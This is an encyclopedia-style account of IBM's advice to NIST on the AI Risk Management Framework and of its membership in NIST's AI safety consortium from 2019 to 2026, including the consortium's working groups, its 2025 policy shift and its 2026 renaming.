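# IBM's membership in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST

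## IBM and NIST's AI risk framework before the consortium, 2019 to 2023

IBM belongs to the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations that work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on ways to measure and test AI systems. NIST (2024) included IBM on the first member list, dated 7 February 2024, when the group was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. IBM was also on the list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. By the time it joined, IBM had been sending NIST written advice on AI for more than four years.

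### NIST and its voluntary framework

NIST is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It provides industry with tests, definitions and written guidance, but it cannot license AI products or fine the companies that sell them. Its main guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST published the first full version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and intended the framework to be voluntary. Companies have no legal duty to follow it, and Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) also reported that it is unenforceable.

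Guidance of this kind can still become law. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) cites the example of New York's financial regulator, which drew on an earlier NIST framework for its 2017 cybersecurity regulation. So a company with a large AI business has good reason to care how NIST words a definition, even in a voluntary document.

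NIST sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that wants software to rank job applicants, for example, could use them.

- To govern, the employer sets policies and decides who is accountable. It might make one executive answerable for the ranking tool.
- To map, it works out the context. It writes down what the tool is for, which applicants it will affect and what could go wrong.
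- To measure, it tests. It checks, for instance, whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently.
- To manage, it acts on what it has found, by launching the tool, repairing it or switching it off.

Governing runs through the other three functions and covers the whole organization, while mapping, measuring and managing can apply to one system at a time. NIST divides the four into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems. Organizations may pick the ones that suit them; NIST is explicit that they are not a checklist. Nor does NIST set a level of acceptable risk. It leaves that to the organization and to whatever laws already bind it, with one blunt piece of advice: where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the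 organization can manage the risk. (The text may change, since NIST has a revised version in progress.)

### IBM's advice in 2019 and 2021

IBM argued for something like this framework before Congress ordered one. On 1 May 2019 NIST asked the public for information on AI standards. In its reply, IBM advised against writing technical standards yet, because the field was young and early standards could obstruct innovation. It wanted NIST to work on shared definitions, data sets, metrics and evaluations, and to bring companies and others together to write an "overall AI accountability framework", much as NIST had done for cybersecurity and privacy.

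NIST next published a draft plan for federal work on AI standards. IBM (2019) answered on 19 July with a letter from Dario Gil, then director of IBM Research, and five proposed insertions. The first repeated the call for an accountability framework and suggested that NIST lead it. Gil also wrote that NIST had worked earlier input from IBM and others into the plan, and thanked it for doing so.

The AI RMF resembles what IBM had described. It is voluntary, NIST wrote it with outside groups, and it has the same kind of structure as the cybersecurity framework. IBM was an early supporter of the idea, but has not been shown to be its source. Congress ordered the framework, and NIST also credits the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body.

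NIST began work on the framework itself in 2021, when it asked the public twelve questions. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, signed the company's reply of 7 September (IBM, 2021). The two co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, a multidisciplinary internal body that reviews and issues decisions on the company's policies, research and products.

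IBM's most concrete offer was the FactSheet, a structured record of how developers made and tested an AI model. A FactSheet for a loan model might list the model's purpose, measurable features of the training data, test results and the steps the developers took. IBM attached a paper on how to write one and argued that the method was useful beyond producing the form, because an organization has to work out which facts about a model matter and what to measure to judge the risk before it can decide what belongs in the record.

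NIST did not adopt IBM's FactSheets format. AI RMF 1.0 repeatedly calls for documentation of test sets, metrics, the limits of a system's knowledge and the risks that remain after treatment, but it does not mention FactSheets. In July 2026, NIST invited comments on its own templates for public AI documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates appear to have a similar purpose, but that alone is not evidence that they derive from FactSheets.

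NIST also did not adopt IBM's smaller suggestion to add robustness, a system's ability to cope with abnormal inputs and deliberate attacks, to the guiding principles of transparency, fairness and accountability. NIST's draft the following year kept the three principles and left robustness among the technical characteristics.

### What IBM asked for in April 2022

That initial draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), appeared on 17 March. IBM (2022) answered on 22 April in a letter from Chris Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs. IBM thought the draft was on the right track and supported NIST's decision not to prescribe risk thresholds. It asked for three changes:

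- NIST should count the magnitude of a harm in its definition of risk.
- NIST should use the words "provider" and "owner" to separate those who develop AI systems from those who deploy them.
- NIST should separate the risks within an organization's own purview from risks to society at large.

On the definition, NIST had written that risk is typically a function of two things, the adverse impacts that could arise and the likelihood of the event. IBM wanted "magnitude" or "degree of" in front of "adverse impacts". A made-up case shows why. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the first fails, an online shop recommends the wrong shoes and loses $100 in sales. If the second fails, a bank wrongly refuses mortgages and the damage comes to $1 million. Both failures are equally likely and both have an adverse impact, so someone who noted only those two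 facts would rank the systems level. Multiply the chance by the size of the loss, and the first system carries an expected loss of $1 a year and the second one of $10,000. (NIST does not prescribe this sum, and plenty of harms have no price, but any sensible ranking needs some notion of size.)

AI RMF 1.0 matches this request almost word for word, defining risk as a composite of an event's probability and the "magnitude or degree" of its consequences.

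The evidence does not establish that IBM was responsible for the new wording. The draft already partly covered the size of harm by describing risk as a measure of the extent to which something harms an entity. NIST's concept paper of December 2021, four months before IBM's letter, had combined probability and consequences in nearly the final form, lacking only the words about magnitude. NIST cites an international standard on risk management and a circular from the White House budget office for the final definition. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists many other commenters, including Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and the software trade association BSA, any of whom could have raised the point. When the second draft came out, researchers at UC Berkeley urged NIST to keep a passage on reducing the "likelihood and magnitude" of negative impacts.

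NIST had offered the draft as help with both "enterprise and societal risks". IBM asked NIST, unsuccessfully, to state that broader societal risks, though important, were outside the framework's scope. It wanted organizations to concentrate on risks they can observe and identify, and each risk to go to whoever is best placed to deal with it. This argument has some merit, since a firm of fifty people that buys a chatbot can test whether it gives customers wrong answers but can do very little about how chatbots affect employment.

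NIST still kept society in the framework's final text. One category of the map function calls on organizations to characterize impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organizations and society, and a subcategory of the measure function covers the environmental impact of training and running models. I think NIST was right, because some harms can't be seen from inside any single organization.

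If ten banks buy the same loan model and it wrongly rejects the same applicants at each bank, those applicants cannot borrow from any of the ten, even though each bank sees a modest error rate.

### Providers and owners

IBM had the most at stake in its request for "provider" and "owner". NIST's draft sorted its audience into four groups. The first, "AI system stakeholders", covered everyone with the most control over the design, development, deployment and acquisition of a system, so it included both the company that sells a model and the company that buys it. IBM objected that this left little room to specify who is responsible for what. It added that a private-sector researcher could belong both to this group and to the "operators and evaluators". In margin notes on a copy of the draft, the consulting firm Avanade objected to the latter group because putting operators with auditors seemed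 to imply that nearly all the risk comes from building a system and hardly any from using it.

NIST dropped the four groups. Its second draft had a new audience section that followed the AI life cycle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists BSA, Google and Microsoft but not IBM. The final version, AI RMF 1.0, describes the tasks of design, development, deployment and operation separately. It regularly distinguishes "developers" from "deployers", as IBM wanted, but uses IBM's terms "provider" and "owner" only occasionally.

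IBM suggested that the life-cycle stages of design, development and deployment, which BSA used in its own framework, would reflect existing practice better than the mapping, measuring and managing functions in NIST's framework. NIST kept its functions and used the life cycle only to describe who does what.

IBM has a commercial interest in how duties are divided between AI developers and deployers. It told NIST in 2021 that many of its AI products are general-purpose tools that clients use to build and train systems with their own data. In such a sale, IBM develops the tool and the client deploys the resulting system, so any duties that NIST, or later a legislature, attaches to deployment will fall mainly on the client.

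The case for dividing responsibility this way is good, even though IBM stands to benefit from it. Suppose IBM sells a text-analysis tool to a bank and a shoe shop, and the bank trains it to screen loan applications. Only the bank has the loan data, knows which applicants the system will affect and decides what happens after a bad score. IBM could not test for unfair refusals if it did not know that the bank would use the tool for loans. NIST accepts that developers often have no information about how others will use their systems, and that a deployer's particular use can create risks the developer never saw.

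The objection is that the same line can shift duties onto customers who cannot carry them out. If the fault lies in data that IBM used before the sale, every client inherits it and would have to find it alone. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that third-party technology can be opaque to its buyers. IBM's own proposals partly support this concern. In 2021 IBM argued that any requirement to assess a high-risk system's impact before deployment should focus on the system's owners. It also held that transparency does not require companies to reveal source code or trade secrets.

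FactSheets are a partial answer, because a deployer with a full record of a model's data and tests can do much more than one without. But their usefulness depends on the quality of the record, which the developer writes. The division of responsibility therefore looks fair for harms that arise from a particular use, but much less fair for faults already in the product when it was sold. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST expects all parties to manage risk in whatever they develop, deploy or use, and expects the system's provider to consider fully the risks of deploying the product. This fits another of IBM's requests from 2022, that NIST acknowledge risk management as a shared responsibility.

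IBM's description of its own market also suggests that a two-way split is too simple. In 2021 it wrote that an integrator might assemble a system from several vendors' tools, and it warned NIST against artificial categories such as "users", preferring real functions such as providing training data. By 2022 it was asking for two categories, though it conceded that organizations do not always fit them and that responsibility should follow the actual role. NIST's solution describes tasks and lets one organization perform several of them, which is arguably closer to IBM's 2021 advice than to its 2022 request.

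### IBM's endorsement and Montgomery's committee seat

IBM publicly backed the finished framework in a statement that NIST published on its page of perspectives about AI RMF 1.0, along with a link to video remarks. IBM wrote that it was happy to have contributed over several years and would help promote the framework as best practice for "both AI developers and deployers", using NIST's terms for the distinction IBM had asked for. It did not name any passage that it had changed. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied similar praise for the same page.

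In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed IBM's Montgomery as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and receives administrative support from NIST. Members serve three-year terms, and the others came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as from universities, civil society and organized labor. In 2023 the committee recommended that the White House encourage federal agencies to use the AI RMF, Nextgov reported.

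## Joining the consortium and its working groups, November 2023 to early 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Under the order, NIST had to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material), guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, and environments for testing them (NIST, 2023). On 1 November the government announced the AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body for testing and guidance on advanced AI. A day later NIST invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would support the institute.

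IBM had been at the White House for the order. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the new opportunities for research on safety and risk management. He also argued that the best way to address safety concerns was "open innovation", a position IBM would soon promote through its own alliance.

### How an organization joined

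NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the Federal Register notice that opened the process, required each applicant to submit a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other capabilities it would use. NIST would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST set no safety test for applicants' own AI products, so membership does not imply its approval.

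According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), more than 600 letters had arrived by 15 January 2024. The consortium launched the next month with a little over 200 members, and others joined later.

IBM's letter would be the best evidence of what the company offered, but no public copy is known. NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information and warned that it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary, so commercial secrecy should not prevent the letter's release.

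### What the agreement asks of a member

Each organization that NIST selected then had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard type of contract under federal law that lets a government laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot pay the partner, so IBM joined at its own expense.

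In the notice, NIST said it expected members to contribute:

- expertise in at least one of 17 areas, which range from red teaming and fairness to psychometrics and economic analysis
- models, data or products that help to show how the AI RMF can lead to safe and trustworthy systems
- infrastructure for consortium projects
- space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences

NIST did not specify how much a member had to contribute, so lending one engineer for a few hours a month or giving a large computing cluster could both qualify. Members also had to work with NIST staff and each other under the CRADA's terms, including those on intellectual property. NIST did not promise to use what a member offered.

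The notice gave the consortium nine tasks. Most were to develop guidance, methods or tools, for instance for red teaming, authenticating digital content, or identifying AI capabilities that could cause harm. One task was to develop guidance on how the parties in an AI system's life cycle depend on one another, which was close to IBM's long-standing concern with who is responsible for what. The notice did not require members to hand over commercial models for testing before release, or to follow the resulting guidance.

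### The launch and IBM's pledge

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. Its members included most of the large American AI developers, as well as Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere, the New York Public Library and the State of Kansas. IBM was a full member from the start, while NIST marked a few others, such as Stability AI, as provisional.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium* names IBM as one of nine organizations that attended the roundtable Raimondo held to accompany the launch. Participants discussed model evaluations, education about good safety practice and compatibility between countries' approaches. Commerce did not record who made which point.

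PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety* has the fullest version of Krishna's statement publicly pledging IBM's support. He said that the AI Safety Institute would play a critical role in ensuring responsible use of American AI, and that IBM would support it "through our AI technology and expertise". He did not name a tool, a model, a research team or a working group.

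NVIDIA was more specific than IBM. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, it said that it would take part in working groups and planned to draw on its computing resources, its practices for risk management and model transparency, and several of its open-source tools for safety, red teaming and security. NVIDIA gave no numbers, but an outsider could later ask whether it had carried out the plan, and nobody could check IBM's pledge in that way.

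IBM was not the only vague member. According to FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders*, Amazon said it would work with NIST on a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable" methods, which nearly repeats the wording of NIST's call for members.

IBM had safety tools that the consortium could have used. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide*, published in October 2024 for its Granite family of language models, describes AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and Granite Guardian, a group of models that check prompts and responses for problems such as violent content or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both are open to anyone, so consortium members could have used them without any action by IBM. The guide credits research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the benchmarking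 group MLCommons for informing IBM's list of risks, but does not mention NIST or the consortium.

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), posted on 7 February 2025, also does not mention the consortium. The post is IBM's account of how its AI governance matches the safety commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which it had signed. It lists joint work with MIT, the University of Notre Dame, the Partnership on AI and the Data & Trust Alliance, among others, so it would have been a natural place to mention the consortium, which had launched a year earlier.

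The omission suggests that IBM did not consider its membership a selling point, but it is only weak evidence about how active IBM was. IBM wrote that the partnerships in the post were "just some" of those it had, and its general reference to work with governments on AI metrics and standards could include the consortium.

### Membership and model testing

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI, both members of the consortium, signed separate agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release. Consortium membership did not require such an agreement, and more than 200 organizations had joined without one.

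No testing agreement between IBM and the institute is known. The most direct evidence is IBM's response in the *IBM Transparency Report* (December 2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. IBM said it did not coordinate with any government entity or AI safety institute on "post-development evaluations" of Granite. Stanford had asked about evaluation after deployment, so a private test before release remains possible, although IBM's phrase, taken literally, covers any test of a finished model.

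One possible innocent explanation is that the institute was in no hurry to test models as small as IBM's. It planned to test frontier models, the most capable ones, and to look first for abilities that could threaten national security. IBM told Stanford CRFM that Granite consists of small models for lower-risk uses. It estimated that training one of them, Granite 3.0 8B, took 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 180 times as many.

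Stanford also asked IBM what commitments it had made to governments. IBM named seven, including the Seoul commitments and voluntary codes from Canada and the G7, but did not list the consortium. Leaving it out seems right to me, because a CRADA is a contract to do research and the notice did not ask members to promise anything about their own products.

### The five working groups

The consortium worked in five groups. *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides from 11 June by NIST's chief AI advisor, Elham Tabassi (2024), describes the groups as carrying out elements of the executive order. The slides also list the documents that the order required from NIST but don't match them to the groups, so the pairings below are based on subject.

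| Working group | Subject | Closest NIST work |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Risks such as false statements that a chatbot presents as fact | The Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF (NIST AI 600-1) |
| Synthetic content | Ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated material | A report on synthetic content, in draft from April 2024 |
| Capability evaluations | Tests of what a model can do, above all where it could cause harm | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities |
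| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | Guidelines on red teaming |
| Safety and security | Protection of models and the software around them | A secure software profile for generative AI |

Another document, NIST AI 800-1, covers the misuse of powerful models and overlaps with the last three groups.

The right-hand column is not a list of what the groups wrote. NIST published drafts of the Generative AI Profile, the secure software profile and the synthetic content report in April 2024, less than three months after the consortium's launch. It had also been running a public working group on generative AI since June 2023, before the consortium existed. The consortium's groups may have improved these documents, but NIST staff and other contributors started work on them first.

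The consortium's first plenary meeting, at the University of Maryland, is better evidence of its own work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives the date as 7 December 2024 and the membership as more than 290. (The AI auditing firm BABL AI, which employed a participant, gave the date as 3 December and the number as 280.) Members presented work on three subjects.

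One was a voluntary reporting template for the Generative AI Profile, which organizations would use to share how they manage risks so that others could compare their own practices. Nothing connects IBM to the template, though it somewhat resembles the FactSheets that IBM had recommended to NIST in 2021, which describe a model rather than an organization's risk management.

Members also presented research on whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The research covered how to assess a model's capabilities, identify who might misuse it and how, and design sound tests. A poor test could mistake a model's ability to recite facts about a pathogen for an ability to give an attacker practical help.

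The remaining presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models that a developer offers as a service. The developer keeps such a model on its own computers and can block a user who asks for malware. The work is relevant to watsonx, IBM's commercial platform, where customers use Granite under IBM's terms. It is less useful for the copies of Granite that anyone can download, because IBM cannot switch those off.

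NIST did not name the presenters or list who attended the plenary. It had promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but Werner (2024) reported in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* that the plenary was for members only. BABL AI publicized the consultant it sent, but IBM is not known to have publicized sending anyone, so its attendance is unconfirmed.

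### IBM's comment on secure software

IBM made its clearest contribution to NIST's work in 2024 through the public comment process for the secure software profile, which extends NIST's general guidance on reducing software vulnerabilities to cover generative AI. In June 2024, *IBM to NIST* (Livesay, 2024) reported that IBM wanted the profile to contain a "clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities" of developers and deployers. It divided them into AI model providers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers.

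Suppose IBM provides a language model, a software firm uses it to build an assistant for handling insurance claims, and an insurer buys the assistant. IBM is best placed to detect tampering with the model's training data. The software firm can test whether hidden instructions in a customer's letter would make the assistant approve a false claim. The insurer decides which records the assistant can open and which employees can use it. A recommendation to "secure the AI system" is not much help to any of them until they know which parts of the work they are responsible for.

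IBM had made a similar request about the AI RMF in 2022, but it included only two roles. The 2024 version is better because it gives the software firm in the middle its own duties.

Anyone could comment on the draft, including non-members of the consortium. Given its earlier comments to NIST, IBM would probably have sent much the same letter if it had never joined. The letter therefore does not show that IBM was active in the working group on safety and security, though it covers the same subject.

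No IBM employee is publicly known to have taken part in any of the five groups. NIST should know who IBM's participants are, at least now, because its 2026 rules require each organization to name every individual participant in its CRADA.

### Groups with ties to IBM

IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open-source AI, and by February 2025 it had more than 140 member organizations. In September 2024 the alliance commented on NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also be used for harm, such as helping to make weapons. Such guidance matters to supporters of open models because a developer that releases a model for download cannot monitor its users or withdraw access later. That developer could not follow a recommendation to do either, though a closed service easily could.

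The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, published in January 2025. That may well be true, but it is the Alliance's own assessment, and other commenters could have asked for the same changes. IBM probably supported the Alliance's position, which is consistent with Krishna's case for open innovation, but there is no way to tell how much of the comment came from IBM.

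The Linux Foundation's AI and data group, which hosts open-source projects, was itself a member of the consortium. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote for the group that people from its generative AI community had joined all five working groups. IBM has ties to the group through its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing how AI models stand up to attack, which earned "graduated" project status from the foundation. But White and colleagues do not mention IBM, and the participants represented the foundation. The group's participation shows that a member could join every working group and say so publicly. IBM has not said which groups it joined, if any.

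## The consortium loses "safety" from its name and IBM stays, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had provided much of the consortium's original agenda. Three days later he signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The consortium continued after the revocation because each member had its own contract with NIST, but the future of the AI Safety Institute was now in doubt. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on threatened cuts at the institute and pointed out that gutting it would fit poorly with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and said that "they understand AI technology".

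### IBM's advice to the new administration

That same month the White House science office and the National Science Foundation asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. Montgomery signed IBM's reply of 28 February, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

IBM wanted NIST to keep promoting "US industry-driven, consensus-based standards and frameworks", and gave the AI RMF as an example. It valued the framework partly as a tool of foreign policy, because it thought the framework had persuaded allies to regulate AI in ways friendlier to innovation. This was a change of emphasis from 2019, when IBM told NIST that it was too early to write technical standards.

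IBM asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws and not require third-party audits. It preferred voluntary impact assessments and bias tests for high-risk uses, with companies being open about the tests they run on themselves. It also repeated its earlier request for separate duties for developers and deployers.

One argument for IBM's position on audits is that many of the tests an auditor would need do not exist yet, and a certificate based on a poor test could falsely reassure people. But companies that test themselves have the same problem, and they also have a conflict of interest that an outside auditor does not, because they are selling the model.

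IBM also opposed restrictions on open model weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model, arguing that the evidence of danger was weak. Among other things, it cited a March 2024 RAND report that, by IBM's account, found leading models gave biological attackers nothing they could not get from a simple Google search. That was reasonable evidence about the models RAND tested, but it cannot settle the question for the much stronger models released since.

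IBM did not mention the AI Safety Institute or the consortium in its recommendations about NIST, although it had belonged to the consortium for a year. The submission is good evidence that IBM valued NIST's standards work and the AI RMF, but it gives no sign that IBM valued the consortium in particular.

### The revised agreement of March 2025

Days later, NIST sent consortium members a new version of their agreement. Wired reported on it in March, in a story that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also cut the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling synthetic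 material, which one of the five working groups had covered in 2024.

Whitford (2025) also reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

Ideological bias, which replaced fairness, is harder for NIST to measure. NIST can test whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently. But to measure ideological bias in a chatbot, it would first have to decide which answers to political questions are neutral, and people disagree about that.

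IBM has not said whether it signed this version.

### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center still tests AI systems, and MeriTalk describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the plan recommended that the consortium bring NIST and industry together to work on a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI".

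The plan also affected NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST explains on the framework's web page that the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The category on prioritizing workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk will therefore have to change. The subcategory on the environmental impact of training and running models could survive if NIST reads the instruction narrowly. NIST has not yet issued the revision.

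On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order barring federal agencies from contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order's definition of such bias included diversity, equity and inclusion and critical race theory. The definition gives some idea of what the administration meant by "ideological", but it is far from a test that two laboratories could run and get the same result.

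IBM got part of what it had asked for in February. The administration kept the AI RMF and kept NIST in charge of it, but ordered edits that IBM had not requested.

### How IBM uses the AI RMF

IBM had business reasons to want the AI RMF to last. On 18 June 2025 IBM (2025) announced that Compliance Accelerators, an add-on to its AI oversight software watsonx.governance, was available. The add-on comes with regulations, standards and frameworks, including the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. Customers can find their obligations and link each one to their AI systems. A New York employer with a résumé-ranking tool could work through the city's law and the AI RMF in the same program.

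IBM's researchers have also built on the framework. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue of AI risks that grew out of a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. The catalogue sorts risks by whether they arise from a model's inputs, from running it, from its outputs, or from outside the technology.

Companies often have trouble comparing such catalogues because each uses its own names. For example, IBM's atlas calls a model's false statements "hallucination", while NIST calls them "confabulation". The researchers therefore released Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that links the entries in different catalogues.

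A firm that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their insurance could use the tools like this:

1. The firm describes the chatbot, and a language model picks out the risks most relevant to it. False answers about what a policy covers would probably be among them.
2. The tools look up that risk in the atlas and find the matching entries in other catalogues, including NIST's.
3. They suggest detectors, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, to run alongside the chatbot.
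4. They also suggest changes to how the firm works, which the researchers took from the AI RMF.

The language model in the first step could miss a risk, and Bagehorn and colleagues still consider human oversight essential. A link between two entries also doesn't prove that the two organizations define the risk identically. Still, with these tools, a small team could put a long voluntary document to use in an afternoon.

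IBM could have done all of this without belonging to the consortium, since anyone can use the AI RMF for free. NIST's framework is only one of several that the tools cover, alongside a risk repository from MIT and a list of language-model security risks from OWASP, a software security group. The product and the research show that IBM has an interest in how NIST words its guidance, but they are not evidence that IBM did any work inside the consortium.

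### The reorganization of May 2026

NIST formally renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, although it had already used the name "NIST AI Consortium" on its website. NIST announced that the group would continue some of its previous work but concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". The new aims include building an "ecosystem" for AI evaluation, investing in science that uses AI, and promoting American AI technology.

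In its Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) cited Order 14179, the Action Plan and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law that had led to the AI RMF, as reasons for the change. It also presented the change as part of its strategy for American leadership in technology. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted to expand its measurement work by drawing on the wider community's "interests and capabilities".

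Six task groups replaced the five working groups of 2024.

| Task group | What NIST expects from it |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) "zero drafts" | Early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) |
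| AI evaluation and measurement methods | A set of priorities among the gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of AI evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks when intelligence analysts use language models |
| AI documentation cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
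| Chemical and biological security | Shared knowledge about new ways to measure and evaluate AI in these two fields |

Three of the groups overlap with subjects IBM had raised with the government. NIST will pass the zero drafts to private standards organizations, which is close to the industry-driven process IBM recommended in 2025. The documentation cards cover much of the same material as IBM's FactSheets. The chemical and biological group, which NIST revived from the old consortium, could help produce the evidence about dangerous capabilities that IBM found lacking in the debate over open models.

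These overlaps would make the three groups natural choices for IBM, but IBM is not publicly known to have joined any of the six.

The consortium's work may extend beyond the task groups. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) summarizes a longer list of focus areas in the notice, including healthcare, energy, cybersecurity, monitoring of AI systems after deployment and authentication of digital content. If the summary is right, NIST has brought back content authentication, which it cut from the members' agreement in March 2025. NIST may also set up separate groups for national-security research and would decide which members could join them.

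### A retreat from safety or a return to measurement

FedScoop saw the new name and scope as continuing the administration's move away from safety, and the change in NIST's wording supports this. NIST wrote in the original Federal Register (2023) notice that much of the research would "center on evaluations of and approaches towards safer, more trustworthy AI systems". The 2026 notice refers to techniques and metrics "to promote the development and use of AI".

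NIST's call for members, updated on 20 October 2026, shows the same change. The original call listed 17 areas of expertise, including safety, fairness and red teaming. The current one lists 11, which include security vulnerabilities but none of those three. The models and data that members offer were once meant to show how the AI RMF could lead to safe and trustworthy systems, and are now meant to "enable super intelligence systems development".

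The phrase "Super Intelligence" comes from a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI developers generally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI, which covers even a simple program that recommends which loan applications to approve. NIST has not turned the consortium into a project on superhuman machines.

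The other reading is that the consortium has returned to NIST's usual work of measurement. NIST was already asking for "proven, scalable, and interoperable" methods when it founded the group. Most of the new task groups work on tests, methods or documentation, and a test that catches a model leaking medical records is equally useful whether NIST calls it safety or adoption work. BENGAL even covers misinformation, a word the White House wants removed from the AI RMF.

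The membership fits this second reading too. NIST still lists METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study dangers from advanced AI, as well as Black in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

Both readings are partly right. The retreat is clear in the consortium's aims but much less clear in its planned work. The aims still matter because NIST has limited staff and must choose what to measure first. An agency trying to speed up adoption might well start by measuring whether a model is accurate enough for an office to buy, and measure its effects on rejected loan applicants later or not at all. The task groups' output would be the best evidence, but NIST planned for work to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026.

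### What members may say in public

Outsiders have had trouble following the consortium from the beginning. FedScoop wrote in its report on the renaming that it had been unclear what the group was doing, because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This slightly overstates the case, since NIST did publish a short account of the plenary in December 2024, though that is very little for a body that had existed for more than two years.

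The new rules make it harder to learn about individual members. NIST said in its announcement that existing members did not have to reapply but must sign an amendment to their agreements, though in the Federal Register notice it wrote only that they "may be asked" to. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, the amendment limits members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed text. A member may state that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and must add that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them. Members may also share NIST's announcements and submit articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. NIST warned that it would take "appropriate action" against anyone who went further.

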